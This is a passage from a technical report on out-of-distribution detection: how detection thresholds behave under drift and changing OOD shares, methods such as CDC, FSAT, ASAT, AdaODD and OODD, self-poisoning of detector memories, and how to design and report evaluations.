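The simplest rule flags the highest-scoring 5 percent of every batch. It needs no labels or calibration set, and it flags the same inputs when drift shifts all scores equally. If a new camera adds 0.5 to every score, for example, the threshold also rises by 0.5. In the earlier example, where the ID scores rose by 0.35 and the OOD share stayed at 1 percent, the rule gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4 percent, compared with 9.8 percent at the old threshold.

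The rule fails when the OOD share changes. If half of a batch of 1,000 is OOD, the rule flags 50 inputs, so it catches at most 50 of the 500 OOD inputs. That is a tenth of them, even if the scores separate the two groups perfectly. In general, the detection rate can't exceed 5 percent divided by π. For large batches in the running example, the rule gives:

| OOD share | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection rate at a fixed 1.645 |
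|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 74% | 75% |
| 10% | 3.05 | 0.1% | 49% | 75% |
| 50% | 5.56 | almost 0 | 10% | 75% |

The flag rate is 5 percent in every row, so an operator can't use it to detect a large increase in OOD inputs. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, the rule still flags 5 percent of it, all false alarms.

Flagging a fixed share of inputs is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time. A team that can check only 50 of 1,000 inputs may as well check the 50 with the highest scores. But the model's answers on the other 950 are not necessarily safe to use.

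### Correcting the quantile for the OOD share

An operator with an estimate of π can turn the fixed share into a rule with a guarantee. Balachandran proposes a method called certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), which takes a window of recent unlabeled scores and sets the threshold at the quantile

1 − α(1 − π̂)

where α is the target false-alarm rate and π̂ is the estimated OOD share. A fraction α(1 − π̂) of the window then lies above the threshold. CDC doesn't try to work out which of those inputs are ID. It allows for the worst case, in which all of them are, so that

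false-alarm rate ≤ α(1 − π̂)/(1 − π)

The right side is at most α whenever π̂ is at least π, so an overestimate is safe. If the window has 4,000 inputs, the target is 10 percent and π̂ is 5 percent, CDC flags 9.5 percent of the window, or 380 inputs. In the worst case, every flagged input is ID. If the estimate is right, 3,800 inputs are ID and the worst-case false alarm rate is exactly 10 percent. If the true OOD share is only 2 percent, the worst-case rate is 9.7 percent. If the true share is 10 percent, only 3,600 inputs are ID and the worst-case rate is 10.6 percent, which exceeds the target.

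The full method adds two margins for sampling error. With 4,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence, the first raises π̂ by 4.3 percentage points and the second lowers the share that CDC flags by 2.2 points. In the example, CDC would flag 6.9 percent of the window instead of 9.5.

Planning for the worst case greatly reduces detection when OOD inputs are common. In the running example with a 5 percent target, if the OOD share were 10 percent and estimated perfectly, the threshold would be about 3.27 even without the margins. The false-alarm rate would be 0.05 percent, a hundredth of the target, and the detection rate would fall from 75 to 45 percent. CDC flags even fewer inputs than the plain rule. With a 10 percent target and half the stream OOD, it can catch at most 10 percent of the OOD inputs, while flagging the top 10 percent of all inputs could catch up to 20 percent.

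Balachandran tested CDC with a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent on 1,695 streams with OOD shares of 1 to 10 percent, on all of which a threshold from training data gave at least 12 percent false alarms. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2 percent and never exceeded 7.5 percent. Its median detection rate was 67 percent of the rate at the ideal threshold, which was set on held-out ID test data. This median was 81 percent when 1 percent of inputs were OOD, but 54 percent when 10 percent were. Part of the shortfall arises because CDC ran at a much lower false-alarm rate than the ideal threshold, which used the full 10 percent. Leaving out the margin on π̂ raised the median only to 71 percent, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

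An alternative is to estimate how the ID features have drifted and undo the change. In the same study, a correction that estimated the new average and spread from the stream closed only about 38 percent of the gap between the actual and intended false-alarm rates.

CDC's weak point is its estimate of π, which comes from Storey's method and isn't guaranteed to be biased upward under drift. An operator can avoid relying on this estimate by setting π̂ to a chosen maximum share of OOD inputs, such as 10 percent. The guarantee then holds for any OOD inputs as long as they make up no more than 10 percent of the window.

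It also assumes that the inputs in the window are independent draws, which is false when OOD inputs arrive in bursts. Balachandran derives a correction for blocks of related inputs, but for blocks of 100 in a window of 4,000, the margin grows to about 40 percentage points, so with a 10 percent target the corrected rule would never flag anything. The uncorrected rule still did well on the 840 bursty streams, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.1 percent, but this doesn't guarantee similar results on other streams.

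### Learning from reviewers' labels

CDC limits false alarms and leaves the miss rate open. Reviewers' labels make it possible to limit the miss rate instead, because they show what the current OOD inputs score. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, adjust the threshold this way while the score stays fixed. A later paper by two of the same researchers calls the method FSAT, for "fixed scoring, adaptive threshold". Both papers treat ID inputs as positive and give them higher scores, so their "false-positive rate" is the miss rate and their "true-positive rate" is the share of ID inputs accepted. With higher scores meaning more likely OOD, as elsewhere in this report, FSAT works as follows:

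1. Start with a threshold so low that the detector flags everything, and have people label every input.
2. Once the threshold has risen, keep labeling every flagged input, plus a random share p of the accepted ones.
3. Estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold from the inputs that people labeled OOD. Any OOD input found among the accepted ones counts 1/p times, or five times if p is 20 percent.
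4. Add a safety margin to each estimate, and move to the highest threshold where the total is still within the limit, such as 5 percent.

The margin has to hold for every threshold and at all times, because the method repeats its analysis of the data after each label. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of OOD labels, so the threshold starts too cautious and rises toward the best value.

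The guarantee assumes that each input is an independent draw from a fixed mixture whose OOD share is unknown. That share doesn't affect the best threshold, but it does determine how long people have to label everything. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured this in simulations with a 5 percent limit on the miss rate:

| OOD share | Inputs before the first usable threshold | OOD inputs among them | Inputs until the miss rate is within 1 point of the limit |
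|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 | 93,011 |

FSAT needs about 354 OOD labels regardless of what share of the inputs is OOD. If that share is 1 percent, people would have to label about 35,000 inputs before the detector accepted any on its own.

These waits would be much longer with the margin that the paper proves. The experiments use a narrower margin, with constants that the team chose by simulating coin flips. With the same settings, the proved margin stays above 5 points until people have found more than 8,000 OOD inputs, even with only one threshold to consider. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experimental results, though they are good evidence that the method works in practice.

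In the simulation, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID inputs misses about 11 percent of OOD inputs. FSAT kept the miss rate below 5 percent throughout while moving toward the best threshold, where about 11 percent of ID inputs cause false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if misses are dangerous, but how many there are depends on the detector. In the running example, a 5 percent miss rate means that 61 percent of ID inputs cause false alarms. With an OOD share of 10 percent and p at 20 percent, people would have to label about 72 percent of all inputs.

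Only a better score can reduce that workload without missing more OOD inputs. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the score as well as the threshold. From time to time, it trains a small network to compute a new score from the classifier's internal features, using the OOD inputs people have found so far and a stored set of ID inputs. It then calculates a safe threshold for the new score as FSAT would, and switches to the new score only if that threshold accepts clearly more of the stored ID inputs than the current one does.

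The main experiments used CIFAR-10 as ID data, an OOD share of 20 percent, a 5 percent limit on misses, and labels for 20 percent of accepted inputs. ASAT started more slowly than FSAT because its margin is 1.3 times as wide, which takes about 1.7 times as many OOD labels to overcome. It later accepted more ID inputs than FSAT could at the same miss rate. Yamada and colleagues report an improvement of over 40 percent in the share of ID inputs accepted when both methods started from the energy score, which comes from the classifier's raw outputs.

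The proof covers a variant that sets each threshold using only labels collected after the current score was trained. The experiments instead reuse labels from the score's training, which carries the same risk as calibrating on training data. The miss rate still stayed below 5 percent in the stationary tests.

Neither method can guarantee that the miss rate stays within the limit when the kinds of OOD input change. Both teams switched the OOD data after 50,000 inputs. When they switched from far-OOD to near-OOD pictures, the miss rate exceeded the limit until enough new labels came in. In ASAT's tests, the opposite change caused no violation. A switch from pictures of places to CIFAR-100 initially caused a larger violation for ASAT than for FSAT because ASAT's score had specialized in the old OOD inputs, but ASAT recovered quickly.

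Using only the most recent OOD labels shortens the violation, but having fewer labels widens the margin and causes more false alarms. Even a window of 5,000 OOD labels takes at least 25,000 inputs to refill when 20 percent of inputs are OOD. Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried a stricter response, in which the system discards its labels and flags every input again when the estimated miss rate minus its margin exceeds the limit. This ends the violation at once, but people go back to labeling every input.

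The ID inputs can also change during deployment. If a new camera raises their scores, the miss rate stays the same, so FSAT doesn't move the threshold and the reviewers get more false alarms. ASAT might also choose the wrong score, because it compares scores on stored ID inputs from before the change. Yamada and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

### Detectors that remember what they have seen

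ASAT learns from inputs that people have labeled. Other detectors learn from their own predictions, so they need no human labels. They store some of the inputs they receive and compare later inputs with the stored ones. An input's score then depends on earlier inputs, so even a pure prevalence shift can change the AUROC.

*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaODD, which starts with a memory of training examples. An input's score is its average distance from its nearest neighbors in the memory. AdaODD stores an input as OOD if its score is clearly above the threshold and as ID if its score is clearly below.

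Once an OOD example is stored, a second OOD input of the same kind would look familiar because it is close to the first. AdaODD therefore multiplies the distance to any stored OOD example by a constant. In the paper's illustration, an input lies 1.4 from the nearest ID example and 0.7 from a stored OOD example, and the threshold is 1. Without the constant, the score would be 0.7 and the detector would accept the input, but a constant of 5 raises the score to 3.5, above the threshold.

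In the reported tests, which used thresholds that accept 95 percent of ID inputs, AdaODD cut the average miss rate of a nearest-neighbor detector from 30.8 to 7.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 54.0 to 16.0 percent on ImageNet. After the update, the ImageNet detector still accepted 93.1 percent of ID inputs, so most of the gain there didn't come from flagging more inputs indiscriminately.

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fixed-size memory of OOD examples only. It ranks each input by how little it resembles a fixed set of training examples. Once the memory is full, a new input enters only by replacing a less extreme one. The final score combines how unlike the training examples an input is with how much it resembles the stored ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, this raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbor detector from 82.4 to 93.6 percent on far-OOD inputs. The gain on near-OOD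 inputs was smaller, from 80.2 to 82.1 percent. A likely reason is that near-OOD inputs are rarely extreme enough to enter the memory.

The memory also helped when the kinds of OOD input changed over time, although how much depended on their order. OODD missed 8.1 percent of house numbers when they came first in the stream and 18.7 percent when they came last, after textures and scenes. The same detector without a memory missed 51.8 percent.

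### How a memory fills with familiar inputs

A detector that stores its own guesses can store wrong ones. Balachandran calls the result self-poisoning and studied it with simplified versions of both methods, one storing apparent ID inputs and the other storing apparent OOD inputs. Each version stores a fixed share of every batch, chosen by scores that depend on the memory. For the OOD memory, the loop runs as follows:

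1. A batch arrives with no OOD inputs. The detector has to store its quota anyway, so it stores the most unusual ID inputs as OOD.
2. Later ID inputs that resemble them get higher scores.
3. Those inputs are then more likely to enter the memory themselves.

Let ρ be the share of the memory that is wrong, and q the chance that the next stored input is wrong. In the measurements, q rose with ρ almost exactly along a straight line:

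q = a + bρ

The memory settles where q equals ρ, at ρ = a/(1 − b), or at 1 if that is smaller. Here a is the error rate with a clean memory, and b measures how strongly old errors cause new ones. The measured values depend on the OOD share:

| OOD share | a | b | Share of the memory that ends up wrong, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
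| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When only 1 percent of inputs are OOD, the feedback hardly matters, because step 1 alone fills the memory almost entirely with ID inputs. A detector that stores 10 percent of such a stream must fill at least nine-tenths of its memory with ID inputs. The top-5-percent rule fails for the same reason. Feedback becomes important at higher OOD shares. At 10 percent, it raises the proportion of ID inputs in the memory from 17 to 74 percent.

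Balachandran tested both versions on 96 combinations of model and data. On bursty streams with OOD shares of 1 to 10 percent, the detector with the OOD memory had an average AUROC 0.163 lower than the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, the loss was 0.114. At a share of 1 percent, the bursty streams lowered AUROC in all 96 combinations, by as much as 0.41. The version that stores apparent ID inputs lost only 0.026, as expected when nearly everything in the stream is ID.

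Storing less of each batch reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In a smaller test, the average loss was 0.08 when the detector stored 5 percent of each batch and 0.37 when it stored half. The failure is also easy to overlook because the poisoned detector's false-alarm rate fell toward zero. An operator would see fewer flags and might conclude that the stream had become cleaner.

Balachandran's remedy is a gate that compares each candidate with a frozen reserve of ID inputs, using a frozen score that does not depend on the memory. Only candidates that score as high as the top 0.6 percent of the reserve are eligible to enter the memory. There is no quota, so an all-ID batch usually adds nothing. With a reserve of 1,500 and batches of 64, the theoretical bound is at most 0.62 wrong entries per batch on average. In the experiments, wrong entries never made up more than 11.1 percent of the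 memory, compared with over 90 percent without the gate.

The gated detector had exactly the same AUROC as the frozen one, but only because it ranks inputs by the frozen score. It uses its memory only to raise extra flags, and the median gain in detection from them was zero. Reserving half of the allowed false alarms for these flags lowered detection by about 11 percentage points. In this study, the gate made the memory safe, but an operator would have caught more OOD inputs by switching the memory off.

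### Why the published results disagree

AdaODD's large gains and Balachandran's large losses come from very different streams. In AdaODD's standard test, the operator sets the threshold on ID data and then feeds the detector only OOD inputs. Every input it stores as OOD really is OOD, so the test can't reveal self-poisoning. Zhang and colleagues recognized that this setup was unrealistic and also tried shuffled mixtures of ID and OOD inputs on CIFAR-10. The miss rates hardly changed: on house numbers, for example, they were 2.3 percent in the mixture and 2.2 percent in the standard test. But shuffling removes the long all-ID stretches that did the most harm in Balachandran's experiments.

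The storage rules differ too. AdaODD has no quota and stores only inputs beyond a score cutoff, which should help in an all-ID batch, though how much depends on the cutoff. The CIFAR-10 tests used a strict cutoff, while the ImageNet tests stored every flagged input. At an OOD share of 1 percent, a detector with 5 percent false alarms would flag about 50 ID inputs and at most 10 OOD inputs per 1,000. If it stored them all as OOD, at least about five in six would actually be ID. The ImageNet results don't show how AdaODD would perform at such a low OOD share.

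OODD breaks the feedback loop at a different point. It ranks inputs for admission to its memory using only the fixed training examples, so wrong entries don't lead to more wrong entries, and a real OOD input can replace them later. The memory can still fill with ID inputs if it has more slots than there are OOD inputs, and Yang and colleagues report that very large memories made detection worse.

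They also ran a test close to Balachandran's conditions, with 10,000 ID and 100 OOD inputs. The AUROC stabilized within the first ten batches instead of collapsing. If the memory had the usual 2,048 places for that dataset, at least 95 percent of its contents would have been ID data once it was full. Filling the memory mostly with the wrong data is therefore not always ruinous, perhaps because half of OODD's score never changes. But the inputs were shuffled into batches of 512, so a typical batch contained about five OOD inputs.

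Balachandran's imitation of OODD also hurt performance when its memory was clean, which is hard to reconcile with the original's gains. Poisoning therefore can't explain all the losses, and some probably come from how the imitation combines its scores or rescales the features. The 0.163 result is good evidence against quotas on bursty streams, but it doesn't measure OODD itself.

Bursts looked much less harmful in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, published in June 2026. It tested methods that adjust a classifier to noisy or blurred pictures during use, while pictures of unknown classes also arrive. Performance declined only slightly as the number of consecutive all-OOD batches between ID batches rose from one to three.

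These streams are nearly the reverse of Balachandran's. Between 50 and 75 percent of the inputs were OOD, and there were never two ID batches in a row. Most of the methods also update the classifier's own parameters, and they don't keep a memory of OOD examples that could fill with ID ones. The original classifier had little detection ability to lose, since its AUROC was 43.5 percent, which is worse than guessing, whereas Balachandran included only combinations where the frozen detector's AUROC was at least 62 percent.

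The declines are also small partly because the paper compares longer stretches of OOD batches with shorter ones, and even the shortest had already hurt detection. Tent, a method that makes the classifier more confident on each new batch, had an AUROC of 38.5 percent with single OOD batches and 34.5 percent with three in a row, both well below the original 43.5. The paper's other experiment mixed ID and OOD inputs within each batch. When 75 percent of the inputs were OOD in both experiments, eight of the nine adapted versions had a lower AUROC with stretches than with mixed batches, by 0.7 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of these differences may be noise, but their direction matches Balachandran's results.

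No one has yet compared the original AdaODD and OODD with frozen copies of the same detectors on streams where OOD inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. Until someone does, an operator with such a stream has good reason to prefer the frozen detector.

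## Designing the test and reporting its results

If a detector scores each input separately, an evaluator can measure the share of flagged inputs once for each kind of input and calculate the results for any mixture. If a detector's scores or threshold depend on the rest of the batch or on earlier inputs, the evaluator has to run it on whole streams. The protocol therefore branches after its second step:

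1. **Lock the threshold.** Freeze the model and the score, calculate the threshold from the calibration data, and write it down before opening the test data. Also write down which results would count as a failure.
2. **Check whether inputs affect each other's scores.** Score the same 200 inputs one at a time, in an all-ID batch, in a mostly OOD batch and at the end of a long stream. If each input gets the same score every time, apart from rounding, the detector scores inputs independently.
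3. **If it does, measure each kind of input once.** Weighted averages and the flag-rate formula then give the results for every mixture.
4. **If it doesn't, simulate streams** and measure the rates in each one.
5. **Vary the mixture.** Change the OOD share, the ID make-up, the OOD make-up and the order of arrival, first one at a time and then together. Include batches with no OOD inputs.
6. **Report** the false-alarm rate, the detection rate for each kind, the flag rate and the precision, all with intervals, and describe the worst batch.

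*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* shows why step 2 matters. The unadapted classifier had the same AUROC whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the inputs were OOD. With Tent, which updates the classifier on each batch, the AUROC fell from 45.2 to 39.2 percent over the same range, and a test at only one of these proportions would have missed the drop.

### Keeping the test data separate

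The single threshold that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call for should be set using ID data, or OOD data that the final test doesn't use. Some benchmarks still reset the threshold for each dataset. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which tests a detector of AI-written text, reports that the leaderboard of RAID, a public benchmark, sets a separate threshold for each domain so that exactly 5 percent of human-written texts cause false alarms. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but it can't show whether the false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold would drift.

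That drift can be large. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) used one threshold throughout. Its best detector falsely flagged 0.6 percent of human texts like those in its training data, 18.6 percent in a second collection and 44.5 percent in a third.

If a score was built using OOD data, the evaluator should test it on different OOD datasets, not just on new samples from the same ones. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted a linear rule to a classifier's internal features to separate ID images from OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the rule's AUROC was 94.5 percent on new images from the OOD dataset used for fitting, but 74.7 percent on a dataset left out of the fitting. A score that used no OOD data reached 80.8 percent. The rule had largely learned to recognize particular datasets. With ImageNet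 as ID data, its AUROC dropped from 98.9 to 91.7 percent, still better than the 89.1 percent of the score that used no OOD data.

Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset. Their result concerns AUROC, so it doesn't show that a threshold chosen on one OOD dataset works on another, even though a threshold is also a single constant.

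### Choosing the mixtures and streams

Suppose the evaluator wants to test four OOD shares, three ID mixes, three OOD mixes and two orders of arrival. That makes 72 combinations. Calculating the results for an independent detector takes very little computation, but a detector that must be tested on streams would need 1,440 runs at 20 per combination. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline takes only nine conditions, and the evaluator can add the combinations that look most dangerous.

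To isolate the effect of order, the evaluator should use the same inputs twice. A stream of 10,000 inputs with 100 OOD ones can have them scattered throughout or in one block. Balachandran ran four OOD shares in both orders with five random seeds on each of the 96 model-dataset combinations, for 3,840 runs. Three features of that study are worth copying:

- Competing detectors received identical streams.
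- The threshold for each batch could use only earlier batches, so a reset could not benefit from the inputs it was about to judge.
- The pass mark for the reset threshold, a false-alarm rate of at most 1.1 times the target, was set in advance, and a final repeat used seeds kept out of development.

Streams with no OOD inputs can expose a flaw in the test. In the spacecraft tests of Mittag and colleagues, every fault began at step 166, so all the faulty steps came late in a flight. One detector separated them from the earlier steps with an AUROC of 90.1 percent. When the team applied the same "before" and "after" labels to flights without any fault, the AUROC was still 81.2 percent, because the detector's score rises during a normal flight. When scores from the faulty steps were compared with fault-free scores from the same time steps, the AUROC was only 53.9 percent, barely better than guessing.

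Some methods judge a whole batch instead of single inputs, and their AUROC can depend on the OOD share. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compared how well several of these methods distinguish contaminated batches from clean ones. When 20 percent of a batch was contaminated, most methods were nearly perfect. At 2 percent, the paper's own method had an average AUROC of 0.94 and the best of the others 0.73, so testing only at 20 percent would not have shown this difference.

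Two properties of the input can also be confounded. In the second text collection used by *Feature-Augmented Transformers*, all the texts from the language model LLaMA are peer reviews, and all those from the language model Dolly2 are how-to articles. A difference in detection between the two models' texts could therefore come from the model or from the type of text. To separate these effects, the evaluator needs both types of text from both models.

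### How many inputs the test needs

A batch of 1,000 inputs with an OOD share of 1 percent contains only 10 OOD inputs, so a detection rate of 75 percent has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 0.75 × 0.25/0.02², or about 470, OOD inputs. Finding that many in the natural stream would require labeling about 47,000 inputs. For an independent detector, the evaluator can instead collect 470 OOD and 470 in-distribution inputs directly and account for the OOD share when calculating the results.

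To measure a false-alarm rate of 5 percent with a standard error of half a percentage point, the evaluator needs about 1,900 ID inputs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the evaluator needs about 300 OOD inputs, and the detector must catch all of them.

Small samples also make the worst class look worse than it is. The NINCO dataset of Bitterwolf and colleagues has 64 classes, with an average of 92 photographs each. If a detector's true detection rate were 75 percent for every class, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 64 percent. An evaluator who finds a class with a low rate should therefore retest the detector on new photographs from that class.

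Comparing two detectors takes fewer inputs if both score the same ones. Suppose they have equal false-alarm rates and disagree on 60 of 470 OOD inputs. The first detector catches 40 of those 60, and the second catches the other 20. The first detector's detection rate is then 4.3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If each detector scored a separate sample of 470 OOD inputs, the standard error would be about 2.8 points.

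All these figures assume unrelated inputs. If a detector catches either every frame of a video or none, 1,000 OOD frames from 20 videos give a standard error of 9.7 points instead of 1.4. The evaluator can account for this by resampling whole videos:

1. Draw 20 videos at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep every frame of each.
2. Recalculate the rates.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

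Mittag and colleagues resample whole flights in this way and keep each faulty flight together with its fault-free counterpart. Their 20 flights per fault contain up to 6,680 scores after the fault begins, and resampling those scores individually would greatly overstate the evidence. The unit to resample is the whole stream for simulated streams and, for one long recording, a block of consecutive batches longer than the longest burst. With only 20 units, the interval is usually somewhat too narrow, so it is better to add videos than frames.

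### A worked report

Suppose the builders of the running example set the threshold at 1.645, using 10,000 sharp photographs of familiar objects and a 5 percent target. They also count blurred photographs as ID, and blur adds 1 to the average score. The OOD inputs come from the hard and easy datasets used earlier, which have mean scores of 3 and 6. The detector scores each input independently, so the test needs one measurement for each kind of input. The counts here are rounded expected values, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

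| Kind of input | Tested | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, sharp | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% (4.0–6.0) |
| ID, blurred | 1,000 | 259 | 25.9% (23.2–28.6) |
| OOD, hard | 1,000 | 751 | 75.1% (72.4–77.8) |
| OOD, easy | 1,000 | 985 | 98.5% (97.7–99.3) |

In the baseline batch, 10 percent of the inputs are OOD, half of them hard and half easy, and all the ID photographs are sharp. Each of the other batches is named for what it changes from the baseline.

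| Batch | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD inputs | 5.0% (4.0–6.0) | none to detect | 5.0% (4.0–6.0) | 0% |
| Baseline | 5.0% (4.0–6.0) | 86.8% (85.4–88.2) | 13.2% (12.3–14.1) | 66% (61–70) |
| OOD share of 1% | 5.0% (4.0–6.0) | 86.8% (85.4–88.2) | 5.8% (4.9–6.8) | 15% (13–18) |
| Half of ID blurred | 15.5% (14.0–16.9) | 86.8% (85.4–88.2) | 22.6% (21.3–23.9) | 38% (36–41) |
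| All OOD hard | 5.0% (4.0–6.0) | 75.1% (72.4–77.8) | 12.0% (11.1–12.9) | 63% (58–67) |
| All three changes | 15.5% (14.0–16.9) | 75.1% (72.4–77.8) | 16.0% (14.6–17.5) | 4.7% (4.3–5.1) |

The last batch is the worst because about 95 percent of its flags are false alarms, even though its flag rate is only 3 points above the baseline. Blur causes most of the increase in the false-alarm rate, so the builders should probably recalibrate on a set that includes blurred photographs before they try to improve the score.

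For this detector, the table doesn't need separate rows for arrival order, because a burst of OOD inputs changes only which batch contains the flags. Nine batches like the first row and one like the baseline have an average OOD share of 1 percent, and together they produce as many flags as ten batches like the third row.

The intervals cover sampling error in the four measured rates, but the rates in individual batches vary more. Among 100 baseline batches of 1,000 inputs, the highest false-alarm rate would typically be about 7 percent by chance alone. With all three changes, it would be about 18 percent, and the lowest detection rate would typically be 4 out of 10. An evaluator who reports the worst batch should therefore also report how many batches were run and how many OOD inputs that batch contained.

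### Comparing a frozen threshold with a reset one

Resetting the threshold has drawbacks that a table of error rates leaves out. Suppose a new camera adds 0.5 to every score in the original running example, the OOD share is 1 percent, and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. For each batch of 1,000, the frozen threshold causes about 125 false alarms and 1.8 misses. Raising it by 0.5 reduces the false alarms to about 50 but increases the misses to 2.5. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 68 false alarms per batch.

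To find the new threshold, the operator labels a whole batch from the new camera. Reviewers would have checked its 133 flagged inputs anyway, so this adds 867 checks. If each added check counts the same as a false alarm, the new threshold takes about 13 batches to offset the added checks. If the operator notices the change after two batches and labels the third, the new threshold applies from the fourth batch and offsets the added checks during the sixteenth.

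Leaving the threshold alone is cheaper if the equipment changes every ten batches, but resetting it saves about 5,700 if the equipment stays the same for 100 batches. Labeling only 200 inputs would recover its cost within three batches, but the false-alarm rate would be less predictable.

With an OOD share of 10 percent, the reset raises the total cost even if the labels are free. It avoids about 68 false alarms per batch but adds 7.2 misses, which cost 72. An evaluator should compare total costs, not only how close each threshold comes to its target. This also applies to resets without labels, which often reduce the number of OOD inputs detected.

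### A reporting checklist

Six entries let a reader interpret the results and recalculate them for another mixture. Here they are for the worked report:

- **Positive class:** OOD. A false alarm is a flagged ID input.
- **Calibration data and size:** 10,000 unrelated sharp photographs, none of them blurred.
- **Target and realized rates:** a target of 5 percent false alarms; 5.0 percent on sharp test photographs and 25.9 percent on blurred ones.
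- **One threshold for all OOD sets:** yes, 1.645.
- **Assumed OOD share:** 10 percent, with results also given for 0 and 1 percent.
- **Rule for resetting:** never during the test. Otherwise, the entry would give the trigger, the data, the number of labels and the delay.

Even the source of a threshold can be unclear. *BootOOD* (2025) says its thresholds for binary decisions come from held-out ID data or from the OpenOOD procedure, so the reader must work out which applies. The table covers four other recent papers.

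| | Mittag and colleagues | *A Closer Look* | Akinrele and Gowda | *Feature-Augmented Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class | OOD | not stated for FPR95 | attacks | AI text |
| Data for the threshold | 30 fault-free flights | labeled ID and OOD pictures | 41 harmless and 108 harmful prompts | 5,838 human and 5,840 AI texts |
| Target for the threshold | a high percentile or the maximum of ID scores | best average of ID and OOD accuracy | best macro-F1 | best balanced accuracy |
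| Realized false-alarm rate | not in the tables | mixed with wrong labels | not in the main tables | given for each collection |
| One threshold for all OOD sets | for alarms, not for FPR95 | no | for macro-F1, not for detection at set false-alarm rates | yes |
| OOD share in the tests | 50% | 25 to 75% | 50% in the OOD tests | 84% and 26% in two outside collections |
| Threshold reset in use | no | no | no | no |

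Mittag and colleagues' tables omit false-alarm rates for fault-free flights, but their published results files include them. *A Closer Look* counts an ID picture as correct only if the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly, so a reader can't tell from the accuracy how many ID pictures the detector flagged.

Akinrele and Gowda freeze a threshold, but they measure its false-alarm rate on 41 harmless prompts, so one prompt changes that rate by 2.4 points. They read detection rates at 1, 5 and 10 percent false alarms from each test set's ROC curve, which requires labels from that set. They also report the spread over three training splits, and *Feature-Augmented Transformers* reports it over five training runs. Neither spread includes the sampling error of the test inputs, because every split or run used the same outside test data.

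None of the four papers reports precision at the share of OOD inputs expected in use, although Akinrele and Gowda point out that most real prompts are harmless. On their broadest OOD test, one of their best detectors caught 58.8 percent of attacks while flagging 5 percent of harmless prompts. Its precision was therefore 92 percent on their evenly split test set, but would be 11 percent if 1 percent of prompts were attacks. The detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers* had a precision of about 41 percent on the third collection, where AI wrote 26 percent of the texts. Its precision would be 2 percent if AI wrote 1 percent of them.
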